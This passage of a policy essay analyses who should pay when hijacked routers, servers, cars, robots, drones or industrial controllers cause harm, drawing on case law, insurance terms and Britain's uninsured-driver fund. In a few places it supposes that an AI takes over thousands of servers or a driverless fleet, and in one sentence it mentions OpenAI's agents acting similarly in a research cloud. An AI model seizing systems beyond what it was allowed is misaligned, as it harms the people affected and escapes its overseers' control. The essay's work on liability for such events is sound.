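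Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. If they ask this about one router at a time, all 20,000 owners escape liability, because the attack needed only 10,000 routers and would have succeeded without any particular one. Strangely, if the intruder had hijacked only 10,000, every owner would count as a cause, because the attack would have failed with one router fewer.

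American courts faced a similar problem with fires. Heverly discusses *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), in which a fire the defendant had carelessly started merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed a house. The house might have burned anyway, but the court held the defendant liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. This test is of limited help to the hospital, because a substantial factor has to be more than a minor contributor to the harm, and an average router in the attack sent 0.005 percent of the traffic.

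The final *Restatement (Third) of Torts* has an example closer to the routers. Three people independently lean on a parked car and it rolls over a cliff, although two of them would have been enough. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes. By the same reasoning, every router is a cause, because it belongs to some group of 10,000 that could have done the damage. But the *Restatement* also excuses a defendant whose contribution was trivial if the harm would have happened without it. One router in 20,000 almost certainly qualifies for that exception, while a data centre that supplied a tenth of the traffic would not.

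Market-share liability is a poor fit for hijacked equipment. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), people injured by the drug DES could not show which company had made the pills involved, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. Heverly objects that the owners of hijacked computers don't belong to a common industry. The hospital also faces a different problem from the DES plaintiffs, since it may know exactly which routers attacked it, but no single router made a difference to the harm.

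Pollution cases are a better match. In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), a Maryland court refused to excuse a slaughterhouse for fouling a stream just because others fouled it too. The court reasoned that one drop of poison in a cup may do no harm, but fifty people adding a drop each can kill. However, the claimant wanted an order to stop the pollution, which a court can grant without working out how much of the damage one polluter caused. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines killed the fish in a lake. The Texas Supreme Court held that the owner could collect the whole loss from either company, because nobody could divide the damage between them. That rule is tolerable when there are two companies, but it would be very harsh to make any one of 20,000 households liable for the whole loss.

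The doctrines for allocating liability in these attacks may be well established, as *Distributed Denial of Service* says, but how a court would apply them to one small router is much less clear. A statute could avoid the problem by making participation in the attack enough for liability. Nash (2020), in *A Proposed Civil Liability Framework for Disrupting Botnets*, suggests something similar. Victims would have to show that a botnet attack caused damage and that the botnet captured the device through a flaw the software industry already knew about. The maker would be liable if it had not produced a patch, and the user if they had not applied one.

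### Four ways to divide £2 million

Once all the owners count as causes, the court has to decide how much each pays. Suppose 19,999 of the routers belong to households and one to an accountancy firm, whose fast connection let its router send 1 percent of the traffic. The last column of the table covers the case where the firm pays but 10,000 of the households never do.

| Method | Each household owes | The firm owes | The hospital receives |
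|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Up to £2 million | Up to £2 million | £2 million, if the firm can pay |
| Equal shares | £100 | £100 | £1 million |
| Shares by traffic | £99 | £20,000 | £1.01 million |
| Fixed charge of £50 per device | £50 | £50 | £0.5 million |

Joint and several liability is best for the hospital, which can collect all its damages from any one defendant with money. Heverly considers it plainly unfair to somebody who owns one or two devices, because that person could have to pay for the carelessness of millions of other owners.

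Equal shares are simple, but each owner owes less as the botnet grows. If 40,000 routers had joined the attack, each owner would owe £50 for the same carelessness. Dividing the damages by traffic has that problem too, though owners of powerful machines would pay more, which fits Heverly's idea of basing liability on computing power. It also requires a complete traffic log, and the hospital's log may have failed along with its service.

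With a fixed charge, owners know in advance what they might owe, however many other machines the intruder uses. But the total collected doesn't depend on the victim's loss. If 20,000 owners each paid £50, a victim that had lost £100,000 would receive £1 million, unless the surplus went into a fund for other victims.

Under every method except joint liability, the victim bears the shares of defendants who can't pay or can't be found. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), Britain's House of Lords held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos owed only their proportionate shares of the damages for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Many of the employers no longer existed, so some families would have received much less. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within three months. It would probably feel less pressure to help a business that had lost a day's sales.

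A sensible compromise would be to make each owner liable for a proportionate share of the damages, but to hold owners jointly liable if they supplied more than, say, 5 percent of the traffic. Several American states already limit joint liability to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold. Under this compromise, the accountancy firm would owe £20,000, which it could probably pay.

### Claims that cost more than they bring in

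Suppose the hospital spends £500 to identify and sue each owner. It would then lose £400 on each £100 claim, and suing all 20,000 owners would cost £10 million to recover £2 million. Claiming equal shares would be worthwhile only if fewer than 4,000 routers had taken part.

Joint liability solves this problem for the hospital by letting it sue the accountancy firm alone. The law firm Simpson Thacher points out that the owners of misused networks may be the only "deep pockets" a victim can identify. Heverly argues that a large owner is better able to trace the other defendants and make them contribute. But the accountancy firm would also spend £500 to recover £100 from each household, so in practice it would pay the whole £2 million. Households would then have no financial reason to be careful, and the firm would have a reason to avoid owning equipment that attackers might want to hijack.

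Small sums are worth collecting only if collecting them is cheap. Internet providers already bill their customers, so adding a charge might cost £5 per customer. If 2,000 of the 20,000 owners had ignored a proper notice, charging each of them £100 would raise £200,000, or £190,000 after costs. The charge would give people a reason to act on a notice, but it would cover less than a tenth of the hospital's loss. Households would also need a free way to dispute the charge.

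### Recovering the money from the maker

An owner who has paid damages may reasonably blame the maker. For example, if the accountancy firm's router had a factory password that the firm couldn't change, the maker had more control over the risk than the firm did.

In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a liable party recover part of what it paid from anyone else liable for the same damage. The firm would therefore have to show that the maker was also liable to the hospital. This would be difficult because the hospital's loss is purely financial, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help an organization with such a loss. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *An Exploration of Strict Products Liability and the Internet of Things* (2018) similarly argues that strict product liability had seldom been applied to digital products because their failures mostly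 caused economic losses, such as the inconvenience of restarting a device. It predicted that connected devices would cause more serious harm.

A statute that holds owners liable for financial loss should also hold makers liable, because otherwise owners would pay for the makers' mistakes. It should make both liable to the victim, then divide the loss between them roughly as Nash suggests, according to whether a patch existed.

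Households won't sue a maker over £100 each either. Whoever compensates the hospital, whether a firm, a provider or an insurer, should be able to bring one claim against the maker for the total, because a lawsuit costing £300,000 makes sense to recover £2 million.

### Owners who can't pay for a catastrophe

None of these methods would cover the £20 billion loss. If each of the 20,000 households had £30,000 in savings and handed over all of it, together they would pay £600 million, or 3 percent of the loss. A data-centre operator with £500 million in assets could pay 2.5 percent.

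Lawyers call such owners judgment-proof. Like the hosting company with £10 million, they take too little care because they can't lose more than they have. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that they may also do risky things they would give up if they had to pay for all the harm.

Under strict liability, an owner with assets *A* who might cause a loss *L* chooses the amount of security spending, *x*, that minimizes

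*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *L*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of the loss. Society would prefer the amount that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*. For illustration, suppose that doubling the operator's yearly spending always halves the chance of a £20 billion catastrophe, and that spending £1 million leaves a chance of 0.1 percent. Then *p*(*x*) is £1,000 divided by *x*, and the best amount is the square root of £1,000 multiplied by the loss.

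It would be best for society if the operator spent about £4.5 million a year on precautions, which would leave a risk of 0.02 percent. But the operator can lose only £500 million, so it spends about £710,000 and leaves a risk of 0.14 percent, more than six times as high.

Negligence again gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, but only to operators with enough to lose. In this example, an operator would spend the full £4.5 million if it had at least £5 billion, a quarter of the loss. An operator with £500 million still wouldn't, because ignoring the standard would cost it only about £1.4 million a year in security and expected damages. Negligence therefore helps with the largest cloud companies, but not with most other owners of AI-grade servers.

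### Compulsory insurance

Owners who can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. Shavell notes that if someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability they would never have borne themselves. A legislature could make owners buy insurance anyway, as most countries do with drivers.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains what compulsory insurance can achieve. A person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, the person also has more reason to take care, because reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would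 save them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected losses without insurance.

Insurance makes operators less careful if the insurer can't see how much care they take. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with full compulsory cover and premiums that don't depend on their behaviour take no care. An insurer can scan a company's network for unsupported equipment and check whether logins require a second step, but it will struggle to find out whether staff read the logs. A policy should therefore leave the operator to bear part of any loss and allow the insurer to inspect the operator's systems.

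The alternative is to let organizations run AI-grade servers only if they own enough to pay for the damage. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentives, but it excludes poorer owners even if their servers do more good than harm. Shavell finds that the best minimum level of assets is always less than the possible loss. A £20 billion minimum would leave computing to a few giant companies, the opposite of what Buterin's programme is meant to achieve.

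Operators also have to be able to buy the insurance that the law requires. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports the insurer Munich Re's estimate that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year. A £20 billion catastrophe would cost more than that. A legislature could realistically require each large operator to carry perhaps £100 million of cover, which would pay for most ordinary attacks but only 0.5 percent of such a catastrophe.

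### What cyber policies leave out

Current insurance policies may not pay for a catastrophe. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks since March 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. Elsewhere, many policies still use war exclusions worded much like one from before the Second World War.

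Whether the market's model exclusion clauses apply depends on who is behind an attack. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) defines a "cyber operation" as the use of a computer system by a state, or under its direction or control, to disrupt systems or to copy or destroy information. One test in the clause from Lloyd's Market Association (2023) is whether the operation seriously harmed a country's functioning by disrupting an essential service, such as health care, finance or utilities. Under this wording, the exclusion could apply if an AI disabled the country's hospitals on a government's orders, but would not if the AI acted on its own initiative.

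Insurers and their clients could argue for years about which had happened. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* quotes a clause under which the evidence may include a formal attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. Other clauses include no method for attributing an attack. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) notes that insurers using them must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to attribute attacks.

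Some insurers look at how far an attack spreads instead. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* argues that this gives clients more certainty, because cover doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. Chubb's policies cover widespread events up to the limit the client has bought, but exclude war and failures of infrastructure. Its *Widespread Events Endorsements* (2021) lets clients buy separate limits for such events and bear a separate part of the loss themselves. *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2021), from Westchester, which belongs to the same insurance group, compares this separate treatment with how property policies treat floods and earthquakes. The widespread events it lists include attacks on severe or previously unknown flaws and on the software supply chain. An AI might use any of these to hijack thousands of servers.

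Other insurers sell policies that don't cover widespread events. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) excludes any claim "in any way involving" such an event, except claims for identity theft expenses. An operator with that exclusion might be covered if an intruder uses one of its servers to attack a pharmacy, but would not be covered if an AI takes over servers at a hundred companies.

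Insurance terms for AI are less settled. Claims Journal reports that insurers have mostly clarified how existing wording applies to AI agents rather than adding exclusions. The insurer QBE, for instance, still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. But some executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organizations. The law firm Fenwick reports more change, with AI-specific exclusions and narrower definitions appearing ahead of 2026 renewals. Fenwick looks at several kinds of business insurance together, which may explain part of the difference.

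*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) says a September 2026 RAND report found that most American insurers had not declared a position on AI losses. An operator whose policy covers hacking in general terms may benefit from this, but it won't know until it makes a claim. Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* quotes one market participant who thinks Lloyd's might eventually require an AI exclusion, as it did for state attacks. A law requiring operators to buy insurance would therefore have to specify what the policy covers, because otherwise they could comply by buying one that excludes AI catastrophes.

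### Whether insurers make their clients more secure

There is little good evidence on whether insurers make the companies they cover more secure. Insurers ask applicants about their security and sometimes refuse those without basic protections. But insured companies may have been more careful to begin with, so a lower rate of break-ins among them wouldn't prove that insurance had helped. Researchers at RUSI, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not yet improved security as much as its supporters had hoped.

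Insurers also have a financial reason to prevent only the losses they pay for. Claims Journal reports that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a claim, so an insurer has a strong reason to care about backups that get a client working again. It has much less reason to look for a neglected server that an intruder could use against strangers, because strangers rarely sue. Owner liability could change this, since a successful claim against the client would cost the insurer money. But an insurer that excludes widespread events has no financial reason to prevent them, even if the client is liable.

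### How Britain pays the victims of uninsured drivers

Drivers in Britain must have insurance, but some don't, and others drive off after an accident. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) compensates their victims under agreements with the government. All motor insurers fund it through a levy. The levy for 2024 was about £507 million, according to *Motor Insurance*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question (Greenwood, 2026). That is about £12 for each of the 42 million policies on MIB's database.

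MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* shows that the fund settled the claims of more than 34,000 people that year and paid out over £400 million. It received 8,206 new claims involving uninsured drivers and 14,712 involving hit-and-run drivers. It recovered only £17.8 million, from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts. The fund works because it pays victims without waiting to collect from the people responsible, most of whom will never repay it.

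A hijacking fund could do the same. A router behind a shared internet address is much like a driver nobody can trace, and the fund could still pay the hospital. To raise £2 million a year, the fund would need £2 for each of the million routers. It would be better to charge providers £100 for each hijacked router on their networks than to charge them all the same amount per customer, which would give them no reason to improve. A provider with 2,000 hijacked routers would owe £200,000, and could save £100 by spending £15 to quarantine one.

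MIB also tries to reduce the number of uninsured drivers. In 2024 two enforcement programmes sent 961,844 letters to suspected offenders, and 627,053 people corrected their insurance status. Some would have renewed anyway, but 65 percent is a much better response than one would expect from an email about a router, whose owner has less to lose. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) reports that almost 160,000 uninsured cars were seized in 2025, although about 300,000 uninsured cars are still on the road each day.

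MIB's *Business Plan 2026* says that claims involving uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to around 9,000, but that progress has stalled. Some people drive uninsured by mistake, it says, and the £300 penalty, about half the average premium, is no longer enough to deter the rest. A driver who considered only the fine would have to be caught about twice a year before insurance became cheaper. Losing the car is probably the stronger threat, as losing internet access was for the quarantined households in the Netherlands.

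MIB wants a right to recover its costs from manufacturers when a fault in a self-driving vehicle causes a crash, so that ordinary drivers don't pay those costs. A hijacking fund should have the same right against makers that leave known flaws unfixed. MIB also buys terrorism reinsurance for the whole market, presumably because one deliberate attack could injure far more people than an ordinary crash. A hijacking fund should buy similar cover.

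The motor model has limits, however. Cars have number plates, which the police can check against a database of policies in seconds. Road accidents happen fairly steadily, whereas an AI could hijack a hundred thousand machines in the same week. A £20 billion loss would equal about fifty years of MIB's payments.

### Caps and state backing

Nuclear power has the same problem of rare accidents that no operator could pay for. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide around $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to handle any further loss.

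A similar pool could cover AI-grade servers. Suppose a country has 200,000 of them and their operators promise to pay up to £50,000 per server after a catastrophe. The pool would raise up to £10 billion, half of a £20 billion loss, and the government would pay the rest. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe were 0.1 percent, the government's half would cost an average of £10 million a year, which it could recover by charging operators £50 per server each year. If the chance were 1 percent, the charge would have to be £500, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

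Operators in a pool have a reason to check on each other, because each pays for the others' carelessness. But if the careless operator paid no more than the rest, it would have little reason to improve. The operator whose servers the intruder used should pay first, with everything it has if necessary. Capping its liability below the value of its assets would weaken its incentives. Capping what the other operators contribute does much less harm, since they didn't leave the servers open.

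### Penalties for near misses

A government could also make operators pay for break-ins that might have become catastrophes. Under a similar proposal by Weil for AI developers, courts would award extra damages for a small harm if the same conduct had risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

Suppose the operator with £500 million has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of contributing to the £20 billion catastrophe. It couldn't pay £19.5 billion of that loss, so other people bear an expected loss of £19.5 million a year. If the operator also has a 10 percent yearly chance of a near miss, a penalty of £195 million for each one would charge it that same amount on average, which it could afford. But if near misses happened only once a century, the penalty would have to be £1.95 billion, which it couldn't pay.

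The same precautions must also prevent both kinds of event. An intruder gaining administrator control over a large group of AI-grade servers is a good candidate for a near miss, because limiting what each account can do protects against both theft and catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did something like this in the company's own research cloud in July 2026. A hijacked router relaying some traffic is a poor candidate, because hardly any such incidents could have ended in a catastrophe.

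A penalty of £195 million would give operators a stronger reason to hide break-ins than ordinary fines do, so the regulator would need its own access to their logs and would have to offer a large discount for prompt reports. The discount would weaken the incentive to prevent break-ins, but other operators can't learn from a near miss that nobody reports.

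## Extending the rule to vehicles, robots, drones and industrial controllers

An AI that hijacks a car or a factory robot could injure people directly, and ordinary liability law handles injuries much better than a website's lost sales. The rule against claims for purely financial loss doesn't apply to injuries. One car usually causes the whole injury, so a court doesn't have to divide the damage among 20,000 owners whose devices each made no difference. Most cars and many drones also have a registered owner or operator, and most cars are insured.

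But owners can do even less about a car's software than about a router's. In 2015 two researchers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep on an American highway. The Jeep's owner could not have found or fixed the flaw. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix it, and their mobile carrier blocked the attack in the meantime.

### Germany's keeper liability

Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, Gesetze im Internet) makes a vehicle's keeper liable, even without fault, if the vehicle's operation kills or injures somebody or damages property. The keeper (*Halter*) is whoever runs the vehicle for their own purposes and at their own expense, usually the owner. The Act caps this liability at €5 million per event for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Both caps double if an automated or autonomous driving function caused the damage.

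Section 7 of the Act has two exceptions that might cover a hijacking. Under the first, the keeper owes nothing if force majeure caused the accident. Under the second, a person who uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable instead of the keeper, but both are liable if the keeper's own fault made the use possible. So if a thief steals a car and hits a pedestrian, the keeper owes nothing under section 7 if the thief broke into the car while it was locked, but is liable alongside the thief if the keeper left the key in the door.

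It is debatable whether a hacker counts as such a user. Schwartz (2021), in *Virtuelle Schwarzfahrer* ("virtual joyriders"), concludes that a keeper would escape liability for a cyberattack only in rare cases. Force majeure requires an event that is external, out of the ordinary and unavoidable. A deliberate attack is external, but Schwartz doubts that it is out of the ordinary, because people should expect more attacks on cars. An attack on traffic infrastructure might be different. A teaching outline from Universität Augsburg also describes force majeure under section 7 as extremely rare.

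The exception for unauthorized use gives keepers a better chance of avoiding liability. According to Schwartz, the user need not be the driver, but must use the vehicle in their own interest and have control comparable to the keeper's. A hacker who steers a van into a building would probably count as a user. A hacker who disables the brakes of a thousand cars may not be "using" any of them, in which case the keepers would remain liable. Even if the exception applies, a keeper who neglected updates or failed to protect access to the vehicle is liable alongside the hacker. Schwartz leaves open whether a victim could claim from the keeper's insurer or the German compensation fund if the keeper is not liable.

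The exception doesn't work well for an AI, because it transfers liability to a person and an AI can't owe damages. A court could treat whoever started the AI as the user. If nobody knows who that was, the better reading is that the keeper remains liable, since otherwise the victim would have no one to claim damages from. German law would then be very close to Buterin's rule, at least for cars.

It is unclear how the caps apply when an AI hijacks a whole fleet. If it crashed 1,000 driverless taxis at once, the company that keeps them would owe up to €10 million for injuries if a court treated the crashes as one event, and up to €10 billion if it treated them as 1,000 separate events.

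The Act also divides the security work for driverless vehicles sensibly between keeper and maker. The keeper must maintain the systems. The maker must show the authorities, for as long as the vehicle is in use, that its electronics are secure against attack, and must report any tampering it detects. If someone gains unauthorized access to the vehicle's radio connection, the vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach.

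The keeper must also store data about accidents and near-accidents, including the software version and any commands sent from outside. Accident victims can demand the data they need for a claim. Access to these records would solve much of the proof problem that makes the owners of hijacked routers so hard to sue.

Makers of ordinary cars must also meet a security rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to run an audited system for finding and managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. The rule has applied to new cars in the EU since July 2024 and keeps non-compliant ones off the market. It evidently influences makers' decisions, since Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there rather than redesign its electronics.

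### Britain's rule on skipped updates

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures, even if nobody was careless. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* describes this as onerous for insurers, who may pay the whole claim and then face a long legal dispute to recover part of it.

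The Act has a separate rule for skipped "safety-critical" updates, meaning those without which the vehicle would be unsafe to use. If an insured person fails to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical, and has an accident as a direct result, the policy may limit or exclude cover for their own injuries. The insurer must still pay injured people who are not insured under the policy, but it can recover the money from the person who skipped the update, as far as the policy allows.

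Suppose an owner ignores several warnings to install such an update, and an intruder uses the flaw to make the car hit a cyclist, whose injuries cost £1 million. The insurer pays the cyclist in full. If the owner has £30,000 in savings, the insurer can recover at most that much and bears the rest of the loss. This is a better model for owner liability than anything that exists for computers, because the victim's compensation doesn't depend on the owner's wealth.

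Liability works less well as an incentive. If skipping an update adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that costs the owner £30,000, the expected loss is only 30p. Many people would pay more than that to avoid leaving the car parked for half an hour while it updates.

Parallel Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2017) records a more promising idea. An MP wanted to put the duty on manufacturers, which could prevent a car from starting, or at least from entering its automated mode, until it had every safety-critical update. The MP thought blocking only the automated mode was more reasonable. That would avoid stranding people, but it would not stop an intruder who can control the brakes while a person is driving. For flaws like that, the manufacturer itself should install the fix while the car is parked.

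The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the update rule almost unchanged, but limits it to vehicles the government has authorized. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers will still pay civil claims from other road users. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to the law firm SHMA, but Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that the part on permits for automated passenger services came into force in May.

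The 2024 Act also changes what counts as a car "driving itself", which matters after a hijacking. Under the 2018 definition, a car was driving itself only if no individual was controlling it. The insurer might have been released from this duty if a human hacker took control, but not if an AI did. The new definition depends on whether an authorized automation feature is engaged. An intruder who switched the feature off and took control in some other way could still put the accident outside the Act. The victim might then have to rely on ordinary motor insurance or the fund for victims of uninsured drivers. It would be simpler to state that a hijacked automated vehicle counts as driving itself.

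### Robots that strangers can control

Researchers found serious flaws in several kinds of robot in 2025 and 2026. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. They found a way to take full control of it, partly because every unit shared the same built-in keys. The robot also sent data about itself and its surroundings to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. An AI agent running on the robot was able to prepare attacks on other computers, so a hijacked humanoid can be used in some of the same ways as a hijacked server.

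These flaws don't mean that Unitree was unusually careless. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, and *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave the robot a B+. A careful buyer could have chosen the G1 for its security and still ended up with a robot a stranger could control. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) adds that the G1's weaknesses are relevant to Unitree's four-legged robots, which share much of its software.

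The table covers four later findings. The details about the Eiliko, a talking toy, come from TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), and the rest from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

| Robot | Control gained | Number of units | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | Movement, cameras and speakers | Two tested; total not known | Maker's servers in July 2026, then a software update in September |
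| Shark robot vacuums | Remote commands and, on some models, the live camera | Two tested; about 674,000 seen online that seemed to have the affected feature | Maker's servers, July 2026 |
| Eiliko toy robot | Speech and memory | One altered; about 68,000 exposed | None announced in the report |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, used by armed forces | Steering, cameras and emergency stop | Not published | None reported |

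These researchers did not demonstrate attacks at the scale the large numbers suggest. The researcher who studied the vacuums saw the 674,000 units on a network but did not take control of them. The researcher who claimed that somebody could alter every Eiliko at once had altered one. The G1 attack could spread from robot to robot, but its discoverer tested this with only two robots in one room.

None of these findings involved an injury, but *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a mock human hand, a result shared at the IROS 2026 robotics conference. A robot that can handle a kitchen knife could injure someone with it without any change to its hardware.

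Owner liability would have done very little to secure the vacuums. Their owners could not have seen the flaw, and SharkNinja fixed it without requiring them to install anything. Owners of G1 robots could install an update, but only after Unitree had produced it. A new database described by Modern Robotics & A.I. suggests that owners often have no fix available. Only 127 of its 255 entries on robots had confirmed evidence of a fix. In 167 entries, outsiders could exploit the flaw over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group behind the database judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though this is not a count of real attacks.

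The maker should pay for most injuries caused by hijacked household robots. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already moves toward this by holding makers liable for injuries from defective software. A family should be liable only if it kept using a robot after a clear warning. A warehouse or security company can reasonably do more, such as keep its robots on a separate network and keep people out of their reach.

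German keeper liability would not cover many of these machines, even outdoors. It exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometres an hour, unless they legally count as autonomous vehicles and are driving themselves at the time. If a slow delivery robot counts as one, its keeper is strictly liable while it drives itself, but might not be once a hijacker switches it to remote control.

### Who answers for a hijacked drone

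Aviation law can be stricter than the German rule for cars. In Britain, section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage on the ground without proof of negligence. It has an exception for victims whose own negligence contributed to the harm, but none for hijacking. The owner can seek reimbursement from anyone else who is legally liable, including the hijacker. Parliament wrote the section for conventional aircraft, but it appears to cover drones because they are aircraft too.

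Germany also makes an aircraft's keeper strictly liable, but, much as with cars, a hijacker is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper is liable as well if their fault made the hijacking possible. The United States has no comparable federal rule for drones. Federal regulations make the remote pilot responsible for a flight, but an injured person would normally have to sue under state law, where the owner could blame the intruder's crime.

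Some drone operators must already carry insurance that covers hijacking. An EU regulation from 2004, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires aircraft operators to insure against claims by people on the ground, including claims that result from hijacking, sabotage or unlawful seizure. The minimum cover for the lightest class of aircraft is about $1 million per accident. The regulation exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms, which includes many hobby drones, though Germany requires insurance for those too. American federal law has no general insurance requirement for drones.

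Strict liability is reasonable for a company with a fleet of delivery drones, because the company chooses its drones and their routes, earns money from the flights and can ground the fleet when somebody reports a flaw. The rule is harsher on a hobbyist with one small drone, but compulsory insurance would make it bearable, as it does for drivers.

### Attacks on water, dams and energy equipment

An industrial controller is a small computer that opens valves, runs pumps or adjusts other machinery. Operators often connect controllers to the internet so that staff don't have to drive to remote sites, and intruders have used those connections in several recent attacks.

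In April 2025 somebody opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. A private company ran the dam, mainly to supply a fish farm. The intruder probably got in through a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach online. The extra water did no damage because the river could carry roughly 20,000 litres a second. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

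That October, Canada's cybersecurity agency reported three incidents. Intruders changed the water pressure at a local utility, which disrupted its service. At an oil and gas company, intruders tampered with a tank gauge and caused false alarms. At a farm, they altered the temperature and humidity in a grain silo, which could have become dangerous. In each case the equipment was reachable from the internet. The agency did not name the operators or accuse any particular person.

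In a much larger attack in Poland on December 29, 2025, intruders hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Polish investigators found that the farms' remote-access gateways were exposed to the internet and did not require a second login step. Some controllers still had factory passwords. The intruders damaged equipment and cut the farms' communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. Researchers blamed Russian state hackers, though they disagreed about which group.

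These were basic mistakes, and the operators were well placed to correct them. A fish farm or a solar company may not employ a security specialist, but it can put a controller behind a login or pay a contractor to do so. It appears that no regulator has fined these operators and no victim has sued them, perhaps because the attacks did little damage to outsiders.

Prosecutors have concentrated on the attackers. In December 2025 the United States announced charges against a Ukrainian woman accused of helping two pro-Russian groups. Prosecutors said one of the groups had damaged American drinking-water systems and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons. She pleaded not guilty.

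English law would probably let the operator of a hijacked dam escape strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owner of a reservoir had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine although he had not been careless. But in *Box v Jubb* (1879), the court excused the owner of a reservoir that overflowed because a stranger had emptied another reservoir into the stream that fed it. A hijacker who opens a valve is a similar stranger. A victim could still argue that the operator should have expected an intruder and guarded against one, and a weak password would be good evidence that the operator failed to do so. The *Rylands* rule doesn't cover personal injuries, so injured people would have to prove negligence or rely on a statute.

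The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, will put more of the security work on makers. They will have to protect safety-related software from accidental and deliberate corruption, and design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines will also have to record interventions in their software. A company that substantially modifies a machine in a way the maker did not plan can take on the maker's duties. But the regulation applies to new machinery, and a waterworks may keep a controller for twenty years, so operators will remain the only people who can protect much of the older equipment.

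### Which rule fits which equipment

| Equipment | Who can best prevent a hijack | Worst harm | Existing insurance | Liability rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Maker | Deaths, possibly across a whole model | Compulsory in most countries | Insurer pays, then recovers from the maker; owner contributes after ignoring an update |
| Driverless fleet | Maker and operator | Many crashes at once | Compulsory in Britain and Germany | Strict liability for the operator, which can recover from the maker |
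| Household robot | Maker | Serious injury or a fire | Sometimes, through home insurance | Strict liability for the maker; owner liable only after ignoring a notice |
| Workplace robot | Maker and operator | Death of a worker or visitor | Often, but cyber exclusions may apply | Strict liability for the maker and negligence for the operator |
| Drone | Maker and operator | Deaths on the ground or a collision with an aircraft | Compulsory for commercial use in Britain and the EU | Strict liability for the operator, which can recover from the maker |
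| Industrial controller | Operator | A flood, unsafe water or a long power cut | Varies, with frequent cyber exclusions | Negligence for small sites and strict liability for very hazardous ones |

Buterin's rule works best for fleet operators and hazardous industrial sites, for much the same reasons as for large data centres. A legislature should also prevent the operator of a large dam or chemical plant from using a hijacker's crime as a defence, because people living downstream can't inspect the operator's passwords, and the operator can at least keep a manual valve that no remote command will open.

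The case for owner liability is much weaker for private cars and household robots, even though they can kill. Severe harm makes precautions more valuable, but making owners liable helps only if they can take those precautions. Charging a driver £1 million for a hidden flaw in the braking software would not improve their driving or fix the brakes.

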